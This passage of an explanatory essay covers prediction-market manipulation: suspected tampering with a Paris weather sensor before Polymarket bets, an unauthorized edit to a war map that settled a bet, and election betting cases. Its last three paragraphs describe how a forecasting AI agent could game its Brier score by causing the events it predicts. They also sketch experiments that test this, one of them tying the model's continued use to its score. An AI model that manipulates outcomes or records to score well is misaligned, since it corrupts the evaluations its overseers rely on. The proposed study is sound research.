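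Technicians from the French weather service, Météo-France, examined the data and inspected the station before the service complained to the airport police, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that traders had twice won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris that month. The reports establish that there was a suspicious reading and a formal complaint, but not who caused the spike or how. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget.

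On those figures, the trader paid about half a cent for each dollar of winnings, so the market had given the event a chance of roughly 0.6%. A meteorologist who made the same forecast would have a Brier score of 0.99 on the question, almost the worst possible, even if the weather did exactly what the meteorologist expected. In a set of 250 questions, that would worsen the average score by about 0.004. Most of this effect would cancel out when forecasters are compared, because nearly every competent forecaster would make the same mistake. But the trader's profit would look like brilliant forecasting to anyone who saw only the account balance.

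Another disputed Polymarket bet, settled in November 2025, was on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of that month. The market relied on a map of the war from the Institute for the Study of War, a research organization in Washington. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance around the time the bet resolved, and that the advance then disappeared. Responsible Statecraft reports that a member of the institute's staff apparently intervened, and that people who had bet on a Russian capture were paid while Ukraine was still fighting for the city.

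The Institute for the Study of War confirmed that the edit was unauthorized, according to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025). The timing suggests a connection with the bet, but the available reports don't establish why the person made the change. The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* says that the map now carries a notice while staff are editing it, and that the notice is replaced once the day's changes are final. A market could avoid paying out on such an edit by waiting for the final version.

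Election markets raise a related concern, since candidates can affect their own results. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that Polymarket's rival Kalshi penalized several candidates in April for betting on themselves. By late October, Polymarket had investigated dozens of bets related to the American midterm elections and referred at least two investigations to its regulator. Much of the concern is about insider trading, in which people profit from confidential information without changing what happens. This can make a market's price more accurate, whereas tampering makes the recorded outcome less trustworthy.

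An AI system that can both forecast and act would have a weaker form of the same incentive, even with no money at stake. After it announces a probability *p*, its Brier score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. The difference is 2*p* − 1, so a system that has announced 90% would improve its score by 0.80 by causing an event that otherwise wouldn't happen. A benchmark system that only returns numbers can't do this, but an AI agent that can send emails, trade or edit files might be able to. Evaluators can reduce the risk by using a forecasting system that can't affect the outcome or the records that settle it.

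As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to test whether language models exploit their influence when forecasting. A first version would take little work. Researchers could describe the fundraising example to a model, tell it that donors will see its forecast and that its Brier score will decide whether it stays in use, and check whether it announces 50% or something close to certainty. They could then tell it that the forecast will stay secret and compare the answers.

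Such a test would be hard to interpret, because a model that announced 100% might have treated the prompt as a mathematics exercise. In a more convincing experiment, researchers would hide the donors' reaction from the model, have it make thousands of forecasts in a simulated world, and train it on its scores. They could then see whether its forecasts moved towards the honest forecast of 50% or towards 100%.
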